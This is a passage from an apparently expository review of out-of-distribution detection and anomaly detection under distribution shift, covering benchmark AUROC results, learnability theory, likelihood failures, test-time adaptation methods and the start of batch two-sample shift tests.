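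One of the benchmarks uses CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as airplanes and trucks. The near-OOD images show other objects, such as bottles and apples. The far-OOD images are handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. Another benchmark uses ImageNet-1K, which has so many classes (1,000) that it is hard to say which new classes count as "near". Zhang and colleagues therefore sorted the OOD datasets by how difficult they were for detectors, so the difference in difficulty between near-OOD and far-OOD on ImageNet is partly a result of the sorting.

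| AUROC | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet-1K, near | ImageNet-1K, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Energy | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| ASH | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| Outlier exposure | 0.95 | 0.96 | not tested | not tested |

ASH, which alters a network's internal activations before scoring, had the highest AUROCs of these methods on ImageNet and the lowest on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues found no method that was best on every benchmark. Outlier exposure helped mainly when the training outliers resembled the test outliers. The highest near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet was 0.82, from ASH combined with a training method that distorts and blends images. Near-OOD detection has remained difficult since then. *BootOOD* (2025) states that post-hoc scores often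 plateau when the new classes resemble the old ones.

Good results on photographs may not carry over to other data. In *MOOD*, Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) tested 15 post-hoc detectors on neural networks that predict properties of materials, such as stiffness or refractive index. They held out one group of materials at a time, such as all oxides or all cubic crystals, across 264 combinations of property, network and held-out group. The best detector had a mean AUROC of 0.53.

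Zhang and colleagues also ran a "full-spectrum" version of the ImageNet benchmark, which adds blurred, restyled and resampled images of the 1,000 known classes and counts them as in-distribution because their classes haven't changed. The near-OOD AUROC of most methods fell by more than 10 points, so the methods' scores depend on image quality and style as well as on whether a class is new. But the classifier's accuracy was 54% on the enlarged in-distribution set, compared with 76% on the ordinary one, so the benchmark penalises a detector for flagging many images that the classifier gets wrong.

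In *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo-Labeling for Robust Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, Gabetni, Rocchi and colleagues (2026) pursue the reverse goal of detecting such changes of style and quality. They report that standard OOD detectors are ineffective at this. The two findings are compatible if covariate shift moves the scores enough to spoil the ranking of new classes but too little for the shift itself to be detected reliably.

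### What counts as in-distribution for a large model

In the benchmarks so far, the in-distribution data are the classifier's training data. That definition doesn't work for a model whose training data cover much of the internet. CLIP, a vision-language model, was trained on a very large collection of images paired with text, and it classifies an image by comparing it with class names that the user supplies. Zhang and colleagues tested CLIP with ImageNet's 1,000 class names and counted any image outside those classes as OOD, even if CLIP's training data contained thousands like it.

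This definition is usable and agrees with Yang and colleagues, who recommend that "distribution" refer to the labels for most tasks. But it changes the detector's purpose to finding images whose labels are not on the user's list, and these images may closely resemble the model's training data.

In the 2023 tests, CLIP did much better than an ordinary ImageNet classifier on far-OOD images, but its results on near-OOD images were mixed. DINOv2, a vision model that learns from images without labels, did better on both after the researchers fitted a final layer to ImageNet. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) set the MSP threshold so that 95% of ImageNet images passed, then measured the share of images that also passed from ImageNet-OOD, a set of related but new classes. The share was 77% for ResNet-50, a conventional classifier,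 69% for a large CLIP model and 56% for the largest DINOv2 model. The larger models with broader training did better, but even they let through more than half of the new-class images.

Some improvements may also come from the choice of training data. According to *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026), earlier papers reported that more accurate classifiers are better at OOD detection, though some relied mainly on MSP. Across 54 models, Li and colleagues found that this relationship was roughly linear up to about 75% ImageNet accuracy and much more scattered above it. Some of the best models had trained on ImageNet-21K before their final training on ImageNet-1K. The images in ImageNet-OOD come from ImageNet-21K, so these models had already been trained on the "new" classes, and their AUROCs were much higher than those of models with nearly the same accuracy. If a developer doesn't disclose the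 training data, outsiders can't tell whether a high AUROC comes from this kind of overlap.

Li and colleagues also tested BART, a language model trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Its training data, Multi-NLI, cover many genres, and it was right on 96% of ordinary test cases. At a threshold that left 95% of those cases unflagged, about 95% of sentence pairs from SNLI, a dataset based on image captions, also went unflagged, which is close to what a detector would achieve by guessing. For QNLI, adapted from questions about Wikipedia, the figure is 83% to 88% in the detailed results but above 92% in the main text. SNLI poses the same task as Multi-NLI with the same three labels, so BART may have answered many of the unflagged SNLI pairs correctly, and missing the shift didn't necessarily let many mistakes through.

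### Whether the scores measure the right thing

Li and colleagues argue that better scores will not fix these failures, because training a classifier only on known classes does not require it to learn what distinguishes them from everything else. A low MSP means that the classifier gives no known label a high probability, and a large feature distance means that the image produces unusual features. An ordinary image can have either property, and an OOD image may have neither.

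Their simplest experiment used a ResNet-18 trained on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks), which it classified with 95% accuracy. The out-of-distribution inputs were dogs, and the network misclassifies every dog because it has no label for them. A network can separate cats from airplanes and trucks using features that dogs also have, and the dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats'. The Mahalanobis score separated dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

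To find out how common the problem is in larger models, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle" for each of four ImageNet models. The oracle is a linear classifier that learns to tell ImageNet images from OOD images using the model's features. Its training data includes examples of the OOD images, which no real detector has in advance. Even the oracle made errors on the difficult OOD datasets, and its AUROC was still more than 5% short of 1 for the largest DINOv2 model. Li and colleagues call this shortfall irreducible, which is slightly too strong, because a nonlinear classifier might separate features that a linear one can't.

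Yu and colleagues ran a similar check on their materials networks, using a linear classifier and a small neural network. The average AUROC was 0.54 for each, and the median was about 0.50. In most settings, neither could distinguish the held-out materials from the rest using the network's features, so a better post-hoc score would probably not have helped much. In a minority of settings, the classifiers reached an AUROC close to 1, so the features did separate the two groups in those cases.

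Even when the features contain the difference, a distance score can miss it because of random variation in the other features. Suppose a network has 512 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the OOD images differ in one of them by five standard deviations. For ordinary images, the squared Mahalanobis distance averages 512, with a standard deviation of 32. The average is 25 higher for the OOD images, which gives an AUROC of about 0.7. If we kept only 32 features, including the one that differs, the AUROC would be about 0.95.

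Li and colleagues measured this effect by choosing features with knowledge of the OOD data. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, to the ImageNet and OOD features together, and kept the 32, 64, 128 or 256 leading components, whichever gave the highest AUROC. The Mahalanobis score improved by more than 10 points on average, which closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle for vision transformer networks. But the 32 components that worked best for detecting ImageNet-OOD made the score worse at detecting textures and the plants and animals in the iNaturalist dataset. A hospital can't choose features this way if it doesn't yet know what its unfamiliar images will look like.

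Scores based on logits also have trouble with ordinary images that are hard to label. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, so a good classifier should be uncertain about them. When the researchers compared only these photographs with ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC was around 0.6. In contrast, the ImageNet models were as confident about striped textures as about ordinary photographs, and every logit-based score performed at about chance level on the textures.

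The paper then tests several popular remedies:

- **Outlier exposure** improved detection of most new classes, but not of handwritten digits. It also cut the classifier's accuracy on covariate-shifted images of known classes by more than 10%, so it made a shift that the classifier might have handled more harmful.
- **An extra "other" class** worked when the test images resembled the training outliers. A network that learned keyboards and porcupines as its known classes, with cups and skyscrapers as "other", recognised bottles and cans as "other" but failed on hamsters and mice.
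- **Bayesian methods** measure uncertainty about the model's parameters. That uncertainty shrinks as the known classes supply more training data, while the number of possible OOD inputs stays the same. In a small experiment, detection got worse as the training set grew.
- **Combined scores** that use both features and logits helped on textures, but gave no consistent advantage on harder datasets.

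These results are good evidence that no single score works for every kind of new class. They are weaker evidence that the scores are useless, since many of the tests use deliberately hard cases, and the same family of methods reached 0.96 on far-OOD images.

### When detection can be learned

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) reach a similar conclusion theoretically in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends their 2022 conference paper on whether any algorithm can learn to detect OOD inputs from in-distribution data alone. They call the problem learnable if a single algorithm, as it gets more of that data, approaches the best possible error rate for every allowed pair of in-distribution and OOD data. No algorithm can do this if all pairs are allowed.

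For example, suppose the detector can use only brightness. Half of the hospital's familiar images are dark and half are bright, and half of all incoming images are OOD. In one case all the OOD images are dark, and in the other they are all bright.

| Rule | Error if OOD images are dark | Error if OOD images are bright |
|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 50% | 50% |
| Reject everything | 50% | 50% |
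| Reject dark images | 25% | 75% |
| Reject bright images | 75% | 25% |

The best possible error is 25% in either case. But the familiar images are the same in both, so no algorithm can determine which rule to pick, as in the earlier impossibility results. Every algorithm therefore has an error of 50% or more in at least one case.

In this example, familiar and OOD images overlap. Zhang and colleagues define OOD data to rule out such overlap, but Fang and colleagues show that detection can be impossible even without overlap. They prove that detectors built from standard fully connected networks can learn the problem across all non-overlapping pairs of familiar and OOD distributions only if the number of possible inputs is finite. They also find conditions that allow learning, including one that covers images whose content and style both differ clearly from the familiar ones. They conclude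 that nobody should expect a detector that works in every case.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) give the strongest defence of the detectors in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. They agree that a lack of overlap isn't enough, and they disprove a conjecture from the 2022 paper. But they point out that detectors work reasonably well in practice, and they look for assumptions that would explain this. One is that every OOD input lies more than some known distance τ from every possible in-distribution input. Any input within τ of a training example must then be in-distribution, so it is safe to accept. A nearest-neighbour detector with τ as its threshold accepts these inputs and rejects all others. As the training set grows, the accepted region covers more of the in-distribution inputs, and false alarms become rare.

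The number of training examples needed may depend on the distribution. Garov and Chaudhuri call this non-uniform learnability, a weaker requirement than having one sample size that works for all distributions. If the in-distribution data also fit within a region of known size, a single sample size is enough. They suggest that real data and common benchmarks may have favourable properties of this kind.

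Their paper predates Li and colleagues' and doesn't answer it directly. The disagreement is over whether the gap between familiar and OOD inputs exists in the space where the detector measures distance. Dogs and cats look different in a photograph, but the three-class network gave them nearly the same features, so they are not separated by a distance τ in feature space. A network trained on many more classes would probably keep them apart, which fits Li and colleagues' own finding that broad pre-training generally helps.

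### When likelihood ranks the wrong inputs first

Li and colleagues criticise models that learn to sort images into classes. Generative models instead learn what normal images look like, but they can also fail to detect OOD inputs. From 2018 onwards, several groups found that generative models can give OOD inputs a higher likelihood than inputs like those in the training data. A detector that flags low likelihoods then ranks the inputs in the wrong order.

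One reason is that the most probable single image can be very unlike a typical one. Suppose each of an image's 3,072 values (32 by 32 pixels in three colours) is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In almost every such image, the squared values add up to about 3,072. An all-zero image would practically never occur, yet its log-density is about 1,536 higher than a typical image's, because every value lies at the peak of its distribution.

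Researchers have tried to fix this by scoring typicality, or whether an input lies in the region that contains most of the data. Li and colleagues object that the answer depends on how typicality is measured. For example, an all-zero image looks highly unusual when judged by the sum of its squared pixel values, but normal when judged by its average pixel value.

Their deeper objection is that detecting OOD inputs requires more than the density of normal data. By Bayes' rule, the probability that x is OOD depends on the ratio p(x | OOD) / p(x), and the numerator is unknown. In their example, normal data follow a bell curve centred at 0 and OOD data follow one centred at 2, both with standard deviation 1. A perfect model of the normal data flags values far from 0 in either direction and has an AUROC of 0.86. A badly wrong model, centred far to the left, flags large values and has an AUROC of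 0.92. But if the OOD data were centred at −2, the wrong model's AUROC would be 0.08.

Their experiments show the same conflict in real models. The Mahalanobis score is equivalent to a generative model of the features, and as the researchers made that model fit ImageNet worse, it got steadily better at detecting ImageNet-OOD. They also trained generative models of several sizes on photographs of faces. The models that fit the faces worst were poor at detecting CIFAR-10 images. Detection improved with better fit up to a point, then got worse again. A diffusion model, the type behind many current image generators, did reasonably well on iNaturalist but failed badly at telling textures from ImageNet photographs. It could often reconstruct noisy textures accurately without having trained on them.

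A model can also capture detail that the user doesn't care about. Suppose half of the training images show dogs of 1,000 breeds and half show cats of 10 breeds, with each breed equally common within its species. Each dog breed is then 100 times as rare as each cat breed, so a model that tracks breeds would score dogs as far more anomalous than cats. That ranking is useless to a user who wants to detect other animals.

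### Flagging mistakes instead of unfamiliar inputs

A hospital usually wants an OOD detector because it expects the classifier to be wrong on unfamiliar images. The hospital could instead try to predict the classifier's errors directly, on both familiar and unfamiliar images. *DOCTOR* (2021) takes this approach by trying to decide whether each prediction is likely to be correct. It describes classic OOD detection as intended to prevent errors only indirectly. The term "misclassification detection" usually has a narrower meaning, and the survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) limits it to errors on in-distribution data.

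*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) identifies two situations in which detecting OOD inputs conflicts with detecting the classifier's errors. A good OOD detector raises a false alarm when the classifier handles an OOD input correctly, and it misses the error when the classifier gets an in-distribution input wrong. If all the OOD inputs come from new classes, only the second conflict can occur, because the classifier cannot be right about those inputs.

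*Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) points out that the usual benchmarks penalise a detector for treating an in-distribution image as suspicious even when the classifier gets that image wrong. The penalty can be large. In the ImageNet benchmark, ResNet-50 misclassifies about 24% of the in-distribution images. A perfect error detector, which outputs 1 for every wrong prediction and 0 for every correct one, would rank the new-class images above the 76% of in-distribution images that the classifier gets right and tie them with the other 24%. Counting ties as half, its AUROC would be 0.88, lower than the 0.96 that ASH gets on the far-OOD images.

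This also weakens part of Li and colleagues' case. An ImageNet photograph with several objects is not OOD, so a low MSP is an error by their standard, but flagging it could be correct for a user who wants to know when a single label might mislead. This doesn't justify the scores on dogs or striped textures, where the models are confidently wrong.

In their materials benchmark, Yu and colleagues measured both how well detectors found the held-out materials and how well they found bad predictions, so the two goals can be compared directly. For the second test, they withheld predictions on the inputs each detector scored as most anomalous and measured how much of the error this removed. On their scale, withholding at random scores 0 and withholding the worst predictions first scores 1. The detectors' average scores ranged from 0.14 to 0.37 on networks from one of the three training runs.

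So detectors that could hardly tell held-out materials from familiar ones still found bad predictions somewhat better than chance, although an AUROC near 0.5 would have suggested that they were worthless. Even the best detector did not achieve most of the possible benefit.

The networks' average error was larger on the held-out materials than on familiar ones in 153 of the 264 settings. In the other 111 (42%), it was the same or smaller, so the shift was benign by this measure. This share is weak evidence of how often shifts are harmless in real materials research, because the researchers formed the OOD sets from whichever group of materials was smaller. But in those 111 settings, a perfect OOD detector would have warned users against relying on predictions that were, on average, at least as accurate as those for familiar materials.

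Yu and colleagues report that, where the held-out error was larger, detectors based on distance or density had higher AUROCs when the difference in error was greater. This is some evidence that more harmful shifts can be easier to detect. But calculating the difference requires the true values for the held-out materials, so they note that nobody can use it to decide in advance whether a detector will work.

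### What a high AUROC shows

A high AUROC on one of these benchmarks means that a score usually ranks the benchmark's OOD inputs above its in-distribution inputs. This is useful when the OOD inputs resemble those a hospital will receive and come from classes its classifier doesn't know. The classifier is certain to get such inputs wrong, so each one the detector catches is an error a radiologist can correct. A high AUROC is weaker evidence about other OOD inputs, because the ranking of methods changed so much from one dataset to the next.

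Even for new classes, AUROC doesn't measure the size of the harm. Suppose Hospital B's classifier has an 8% error rate on familiar diseases, and a share s of its patients have diseases the classifier has no label for. It gets all of those patients wrong, which raises its overall error rate by s × 92 percentage points, or 0.9 points if they make up 1% of patients and 18.4 points if they make up 20%. The detector's AUROC is the same in both cases because it doesn't depend on how common OOD inputs are.

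Under covariate shift, AUROC doesn't even show whether the shift helps or hurts the classifier, because calculating it doesn't involve comparing the classifier's predictions with the correct labels. The same is true of the distances between distributions discussed earlier.

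## Experiments in which normal data change and the anomaly detector does not

Experiments on normality shift test anomaly detectors that do the main task themselves, such as finding disease, after the normal data have changed.

### How false alarms turn into missed anomalies

Suppose Hospital A's detector gives healthy X-rays scores that follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Scores for diseased X-rays follow one with mean 3 and the same standard deviation. The hospital flags every score above 2. A new scanner then adds 1.5 to every healthy image's score and leaves the diseased scores as they were. Among 1,000 patients, 50 of them diseased, the results are:

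| | False alarms, of 950 healthy | Diseases found, of 50 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old scanner, threshold 2 | 22 | 42 | 0.98 |
| New scanner, threshold 2 | 293 | 42 | 0.86 |
| New scanner, threshold 3.5 | 22 | 15 | 0.86 |

If the hospital keeps its threshold, radiologists must read 293 healthy images instead of 22. Raising the threshold to 3.5 stops the extra false alarms, but the detector then misses 35 of the 50 diseased patients.

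The harm also depends on how the shift affects the anomalies' scores. If the scanner adds 1.5 to the diseased scores too, a threshold of 3.5 restores the original performance. If it adds 4 to the healthy scores alone, healthy images usually score higher than diseased ones. The AUROC is then 0.24, which is worse than guessing, and changing the threshold cannot fix the ranking.

### Ten years of network traffic

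Something close to that last case happened in Kyoto-2006+, a record of network traffic at Kyoto University from November 2006 to December 2015. Dragoi, Burceanu and colleagues (2022) built the *AnoShift* benchmark from it. Most of the traffic went to 348 honeypots, decoy computers that request no connections, so almost any traffic they receive is suspect. The normal traffic came from a separate server that handled mail and domain name (DNS) lookups.

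The researchers trained 11 detectors on normal traffic from 2006–2010. They then tested them on held-out traffic from the same years and on two later periods. These are the AUROCs for six of the detectors:

| Detector | What makes a record anomalous | 2006–2010 | 2011–2013 | 2014–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep SVDD | It lies far from the centre of a learned sphere | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.35 |
| Local outlier factor | Its surroundings are sparser than its neighbours' | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.35 |
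| Isolation forest | A few random splits separate it from the rest | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| COPOD | Its values are extreme | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Masked model (BERT) | Its hidden features are hard to predict from the others | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.28 |
| Autoencoder | The model reconstructs it badly | 0.81 | 0.44 | 0.20 |

In 2014–2015, 10 of the 11 detectors did worse than chance, and COPOD did no better than chance. Dragoi and colleagues measured the distances between the yearly datasets and found that normal traffic had moved far from the training data while attacks had moved close to it. They suggest that this was partly because DNS traffic rose from 4% of the total in 2013 to 37% in 2014. XGBoost, a classifier trained on labelled attacks as well as normal traffic from the earlier years, also failed, with its AUROC falling from 0.998 to 0.39.

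The period averages make the decline look steadier than it was. On yearly samples, the masked model scored 0.88, 0.88 and 0.82 in 2011–2013, then 0.22 in 2014 and 0.37 in 2015, which looks more like one abrupt change than gradual ageing. Part of the earlier decline also came from grouping connection times and byte counts into bins during data preparation. Without the bins, the isolation forest scored 0.95 and the autoencoder 0.87 in 2011–2013, though both still scored below 0.35 in 2014–2015.

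Dragoi and colleagues then tried distillation on the masked model, training a fresh model on each successive year up to 2010 and penalising it for departing from the previous model's predictions. The distilled model's average AUROC over 2011–2015 was 0.66, against 0.63 for a model trained on all five early years at once. In 2014, distillation raised the AUROC only from 0.21 to 0.23. Neither model was trained on data from after 2010, so distillation made the detector slightly more robust without adapting it to the new traffic. More recent training data did not help with the abrupt change either. Under all the training methods they compared, models trained only up to 2007 did better on 2014 and 2015 than models trained up to 2010.

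The benchmark shows how badly detectors can fail, but it is poor evidence of how often they fail, because the researchers picked Kyoto-2006+ for its shift and found no clear shift in the system logs they also examined. They also warn that traffic from one server covers few kinds of normal behaviour, and that the labelling software may have missed attacks.

### Images in a new style

Cao, Zhu and Pang (2023), in *Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shift*, tested detectors on four image benchmarks. Each detector trained on normal images in one style and then had to find anomalies in others:

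- Factory products, with changes in brightness or contrast, blur, or added noise.
- CIFAR-10 photographs, with the same distortions.
- Handwritten digits, with coloured patches added.
- Photographs of animals, people and objects, replaced by art, cartoons or sketches.

In the datasets other than the factory data, one class usually counted as normal and the rest as anomalies. A detector trained on photographs of dogs should therefore accept a sketch of a dog and flag a sketch of a house.

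RD4AD was one of the best detectors on the original images. It uses a fixed network to extract features from an image and trains a second network to reconstruct them from a compressed version. Because the second network is trained only on normal images, a poor reconstruction suggests an anomaly. RD4AD's AUROC on digits fell from 0.99 to 0.58 when the coloured patches appeared. On factory products it stayed at 0.90 or above, and blur raised it slightly. The new style affected normal and anomalous images alike, so a new threshold could not fix the fall on digits.

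Researchers have developed many methods for keeping classifiers accurate on new styles, a problem called OOD generalisation. Cao and colleagues found that these methods transfer poorly to anomaly detection. Many need labels for the class or style of each image, and the training set here has only one class. Training a classifier to tell dogs from houses in several styles pushes it to ignore style, but a detector trained only on photographed dogs has no examples to show whether colour or shape makes a dog normal. Methods that create altered training images need no labels, but the altered images may be too close to the originals to help, or may accidentally be anomalies. Cao and colleagues added four such methods to RD4AD, singly or in pairs, and the AUROC on coloured digits stayed between 0.57 and 0.60.

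Their own method, GNL, is meant to align normal images across styles. During training, it creates two altered versions of each normal image and penalises differences between their features and the original's. The researchers left out shears and sideways shifts because these could turn a normal image into an anomaly. During testing, GNL picks a random normal training image and moves the test image's features towards that image's by sorting both sets of values and averaging those of equal rank. If the test image has values of 10, 20 and 60 and the training image has 2, 4 and 6, an equal blend gives 6, 12 and 33. The range changes, but the largest value stays in the same place in the image, so much of the content is preserved.

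The paper reports AUROC gains of over 10%, but GNL beat the best competing method on each test by that much only on coloured digits, where it scored 0.71 against 0.60. It led by three points on art and five on cartoons, and trailed by one on sketches. On distorted products and CIFAR-10 images, it ranged from three points behind to three ahead. Its advantage was larger for severe distortions. At the two strongest contrast settings for factory products, its AUROC fell by about five points, while the AUROCs of three competing methods fell by 30 to 35.

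### Detectors that update themselves

GNL finishes training before it receives data in the new style. Test-time adaptation also updates a detector on the unlabelled data it receives in use. These data contain anomalies, so a careless update can make the detector treat them as normal.

Huang, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Normality Shifts*, address this risk for tabular data such as medical measurements. Their method, RTTAD, starts with a model that reconstructs normal rows from partly masked copies, and then adapts it as follows:

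1. Score every incoming row by its reconstruction error.
2. Treat the lowest-scoring rows as normal and the highest-scoring as anomalous, and leave out the uncertain rows in between.
3. Update the model to reconstruct the presumed normal rows better and the presumed anomalies worse.
4. In the same update, pull the internal representation of each presumed normal row towards its three nearest known normal rows, and push presumed anomalies away from theirs.
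5. Add the presumed normal rows to the known ones and repeat until too few confident rows remain.

Across 15 datasets, the average AUROC was 0.84 with adaptation and 0.78 without it. The best rival method averaged 0.81. The average fell to 0.64 when Huang and colleagues removed the pulling and pushing in step 4, and to 0.66 when they adapted the model to the current data without retaining the earlier normal patterns. Both results are worse than the 0.78 the detector averaged without adaptation.

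For networks of people or accounts, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Anomaly Detection Under Normality Distribution Shift in Dynamic Graphs*, rescale the data instead of updating the detector. Their method, WhENDS, looks for anomalous links, such as a suspicious message between two users. It divides time into snapshots and represents each link as a list of numbers, z. It then estimates the mean μ and covariance Σ of the normal links in each snapshot and computes

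z̃ = Σ^(−1/2) (z − μ)

This step, called whitening, gives normal links a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. Suppose each link is described by one number, and normal links have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 in January, and a mean of 16 and a standard deviation of 4 in June. A value of 18 is four standard deviations above the mean in January and half a standard deviation above it in June.

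The method cannot compute μ and Σ directly, because the normal links are not identified in advance. A neural network therefore estimates how far anomalies have distorted the statistics of all links. It is trained on snapshots to which the researchers added 1% to 10% random links. A second component tracks how the normal statistics change over time. On four datasets, Xu and colleagues report an average gain of 2.36% in AUROC over the best earlier methods. The gain was 5.38% on messages between students but only 0.77% on replies on the news site Digg. Without the estimation and whitening, AUROC fell by 3.69% on average.

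Other data return to earlier kinds of normal. A heart trace looks different when its owner runs, and heavy summer rain is normal every August but rare over the whole year. Park, Chiang and Milani (2025), in *Adaptive Anomaly Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift*, designed AnDri for such time series. It keeps a library of normal patterns and switches them on and off:

1. Divide the training series into short stretches and group similar ones, merging only groups that are close in time. Drop groups below a minimum size and store the average of each remaining group as a normal pattern.
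2. Give each pattern a distance limit, equal to the average distance of its members plus three standard deviations, and a minimum frequency based on how consistently it appeared in training.
3. Activate the patterns that match recent data often enough, and deactivate the others.
4. Score each new stretch by its distance from the nearest active pattern.
5. If no pattern is active, group the recent stretches. Add any sufficiently large group to the library as a new normal, and otherwise treat the current stretch as an anomaly.

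If the members of a group lie on average 2 units from their pattern, with a standard deviation of 0.5, a new stretch fully matches the pattern when it lies within 3.5 units of it. Park and colleagues report that AnDri matched or outperformed existing methods on real datasets, with the largest gains on single-variable series with short-lived, recurring normal patterns.

In network intrusion detection, analysts can label some of the new traffic. OWAD, a 2023 framework, detects a shift in normal traffic, selects records that account for it while limiting the labelling work, and updates the detector. It also limits changes to the parameters that matter most for the old data, so that the detector doesn't forget what it learned from that data. *Shift Detection and Adaptation for Network Intrusion Detection* (Mousavipour, Dimanchev and Ghaderi, 2025), which is the source for this description of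 OWAD, uses automatic labels instead of analysts. Its model trains on labelled normal traffic and attacks and measures how similar each record is to the average normal record. The method fits one bell curve to the similarity scores of normal training records and another to those of attacks. A new record gets the label of the curve that makes its score more likely.

The system then compares old and new records by their estimated probability of being normal. If a statistical test finds a difference, the system selects a small set of records, old and new, that reproduces the new distribution. It updates a copy of the model on this set while keeping the similarities between pairs of records close to those in the old model.

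Mousavipour and colleagues report F1 scores up to 11.72% higher than OWAD's. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks found. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adaptation, because their model learned from labelled attacks and OWAD learned only from normal traffic. In one test, they trained their model on 2017 traffic and adapted it to 2019 traffic, which had so few normal records that they generated synthetic ones. These make up about 98% of the normal records in the balanced 2019 data.

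### A new normal or a lasting anomaly

Suppose 20 X-rays a day at Hospital B begin to show a faint haze. A new scanner might be adding haze to images of healthy lungs, or dust from a local factory might be damaging patients' lungs. If the images are identical in both cases, a detector without labels must treat the cases alike, as with the two columns of the earlier hospital table.

Suppose the detector accepts a pattern as normal after 200 examples, which takes ten days. If the scanner causes the pattern, the hospital gets 200 false alarms before the alarms stop. If dust causes it, those 200 alarms are correct, and the detector then raises no alarm for any later patient with the disease. A longer wait would produce more false alarms if the scanner is the cause, and if dust is the cause, the detector would still start missing patients, only later.

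Park and colleagues call this problem "drift-anomaly ambiguity" and consider it inherent wherever both changes occur together. The rules that these studies use to resolve it fail in different ways:

| Rule | Used by | New normal it may reject | Anomaly it may accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept what recurs often enough | Park and colleagues | A rare but harmless event | A fault that keeps recurring |
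| Accept what resembles known normal data | Huang and colleagues; Mousavipour and colleagues | Normal data unlike any in training | An attack that resembles normal traffic |
| Align new data with old | Cao and colleagues; Xu and colleagues | A change that affects only some normal data | A defect in the property that alignment removes |
| Ask people for labels | OWAD | One that the labeller mistakes for an anomaly | One that the labeller misses or never sees |

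AnDri has some protection against recurring faults, because it looks for new patterns only when no known pattern is active. A fault that briefly interrupts a machine every hour should stay anomalous while normal operation continues. But if a fault replaces normal operation entirely and lasts long enough, AnDri could add it to its library of normal patterns. AnDri could also score an anomaly as normal if it closely matches an old pattern, for example by reactivating the stored running pattern when a patient's heart races at rest.

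On one dataset of handwritten digits, only 7% of the rows that RTTAD's similarity rule presumed to be anomalies were anomalies in the first round, and none were in the next three. The rows it presumed normal were all normal, however, and adaptation still raised the AUROC from 0.41 to 0.73. On a dataset of fetal heart measurements, up to 26% of the presumed normal rows in a round were anomalies, and the AUROC rose only from 0.59 to 0.64. Two datasets can't establish why the gains differed, but mistaking anomalies for normal rows is the more worrying error, because the update then trains the detector to treat anomalies as normal.

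Alignment is safest when anomalies are rare and differ from normal data in ways that the shift does not. If a factory part's only defect is that it is too dark, GNL's blending could hide the defect. For WhENDS, suppose normal links have an average value of 0 and anomalous links have a value of 10. If 10% of links are anomalous, the overall average moves to 1, which is about the size of error the network was trained to correct. If 40% are anomalous, the average moves to 4, well outside the range it was trained on.

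Human labels add information that the other rules lack, and a few labels can settle the simplest cases. If a radiologist examines 20 randomly chosen hazy X-rays and finds them all healthy, the hospital can be 95% confident that at most about 14% of such images show disease. To lower that limit to 1%, the radiologist would need to examine about 300 and find them all healthy. Labels help only if the labeller can recognise the anomaly, which is difficult with a new kind of attack. An attacker can also change traffic slowly, so that an adapting detector accepts each small change.

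### What synthetic shifts leave out

Researchers created many of the shifts in these experiments. Cao and colleagues distorted images or took them from collections in other styles. Huang and colleagues split the normal rows of each dataset into clusters, trained on part of the largest and put the other clusters into the test set. In their controlled test of shift, Xu and colleagues added random noise to users' features at every time step and inserted links as the anomalies.

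These experiments provide correct labels and let researchers vary the strength of a shift. But the researchers decide in advance which changes are normal, and someone operating a detector doesn't know this. Researchers who hold a cluster of ordinary patients out of training know that the cluster is normal, whereas a new cluster in a real hospital might be a new disease. The anomalies in these experiments also stay the same when the normal data shift. In the Kyoto traffic, attacks moved towards the old normal data while normal traffic moved away from it, which made detectors perform worse than chance.

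A more direct test would introduce a harmless change and a lasting fault that are equally common and equally far from the old normal data, then measure how much of each an adapting detector accepts as normal. Neither Huang and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues ran such a test, so their higher AUROCs don't show how often adaptation would make a detector stop flagging a new, lasting fault.

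## Experiments that test a whole batch of data for shift

A distribution can shift while every input still looks ordinary. Suppose Hospital B's X-rays are on average 0.3 standard deviations brighter than Hospital A's. A detector that scores one image at a time by its brightness separates the two hospitals with an AUROC of only 0.58. But the average brightness of 100 images varies a tenth as much as the brightness of one, so the same shift moves that average by three standard errors. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, give the example of a pneumonia classifier that labels about 0.1% of patients positive for months, then 5% in one week of January, a change that is suspicious in the weekly count but not in any single prediction.

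A two-sample test starts from the null hypothesis that both samples come from the same distribution. It reduces the difference between the samples to one number, the test statistic. The p-value is the probability of a statistic at least that large if the null hypothesis is true. If the p-value falls below a significance level chosen in advance, usually 5%, the test rejects the null hypothesis and reports a shift. The test's power is the probability that it detects a shift when one exists.

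### From images to a short list of numbers

A small CIFAR-10 photograph already consists of 3,072 values, and two-sample tests lose power when the data have many dimensions. Rabanser and colleagues therefore compressed the images before testing them. They compared several ways of doing this with a baseline that used the raw pixels:

- Principal component analysis, keeping 32 components.
- Random projection, which turns an image into 32 random weighted sums of its pixels.
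- An autoencoder's first half, which compresses an image to 32 numbers. They tried a trained network and an untrained one with random weights.
- The outputs of the classifier that the hospital already uses, either its softmax probabilities or only the class it predicts.

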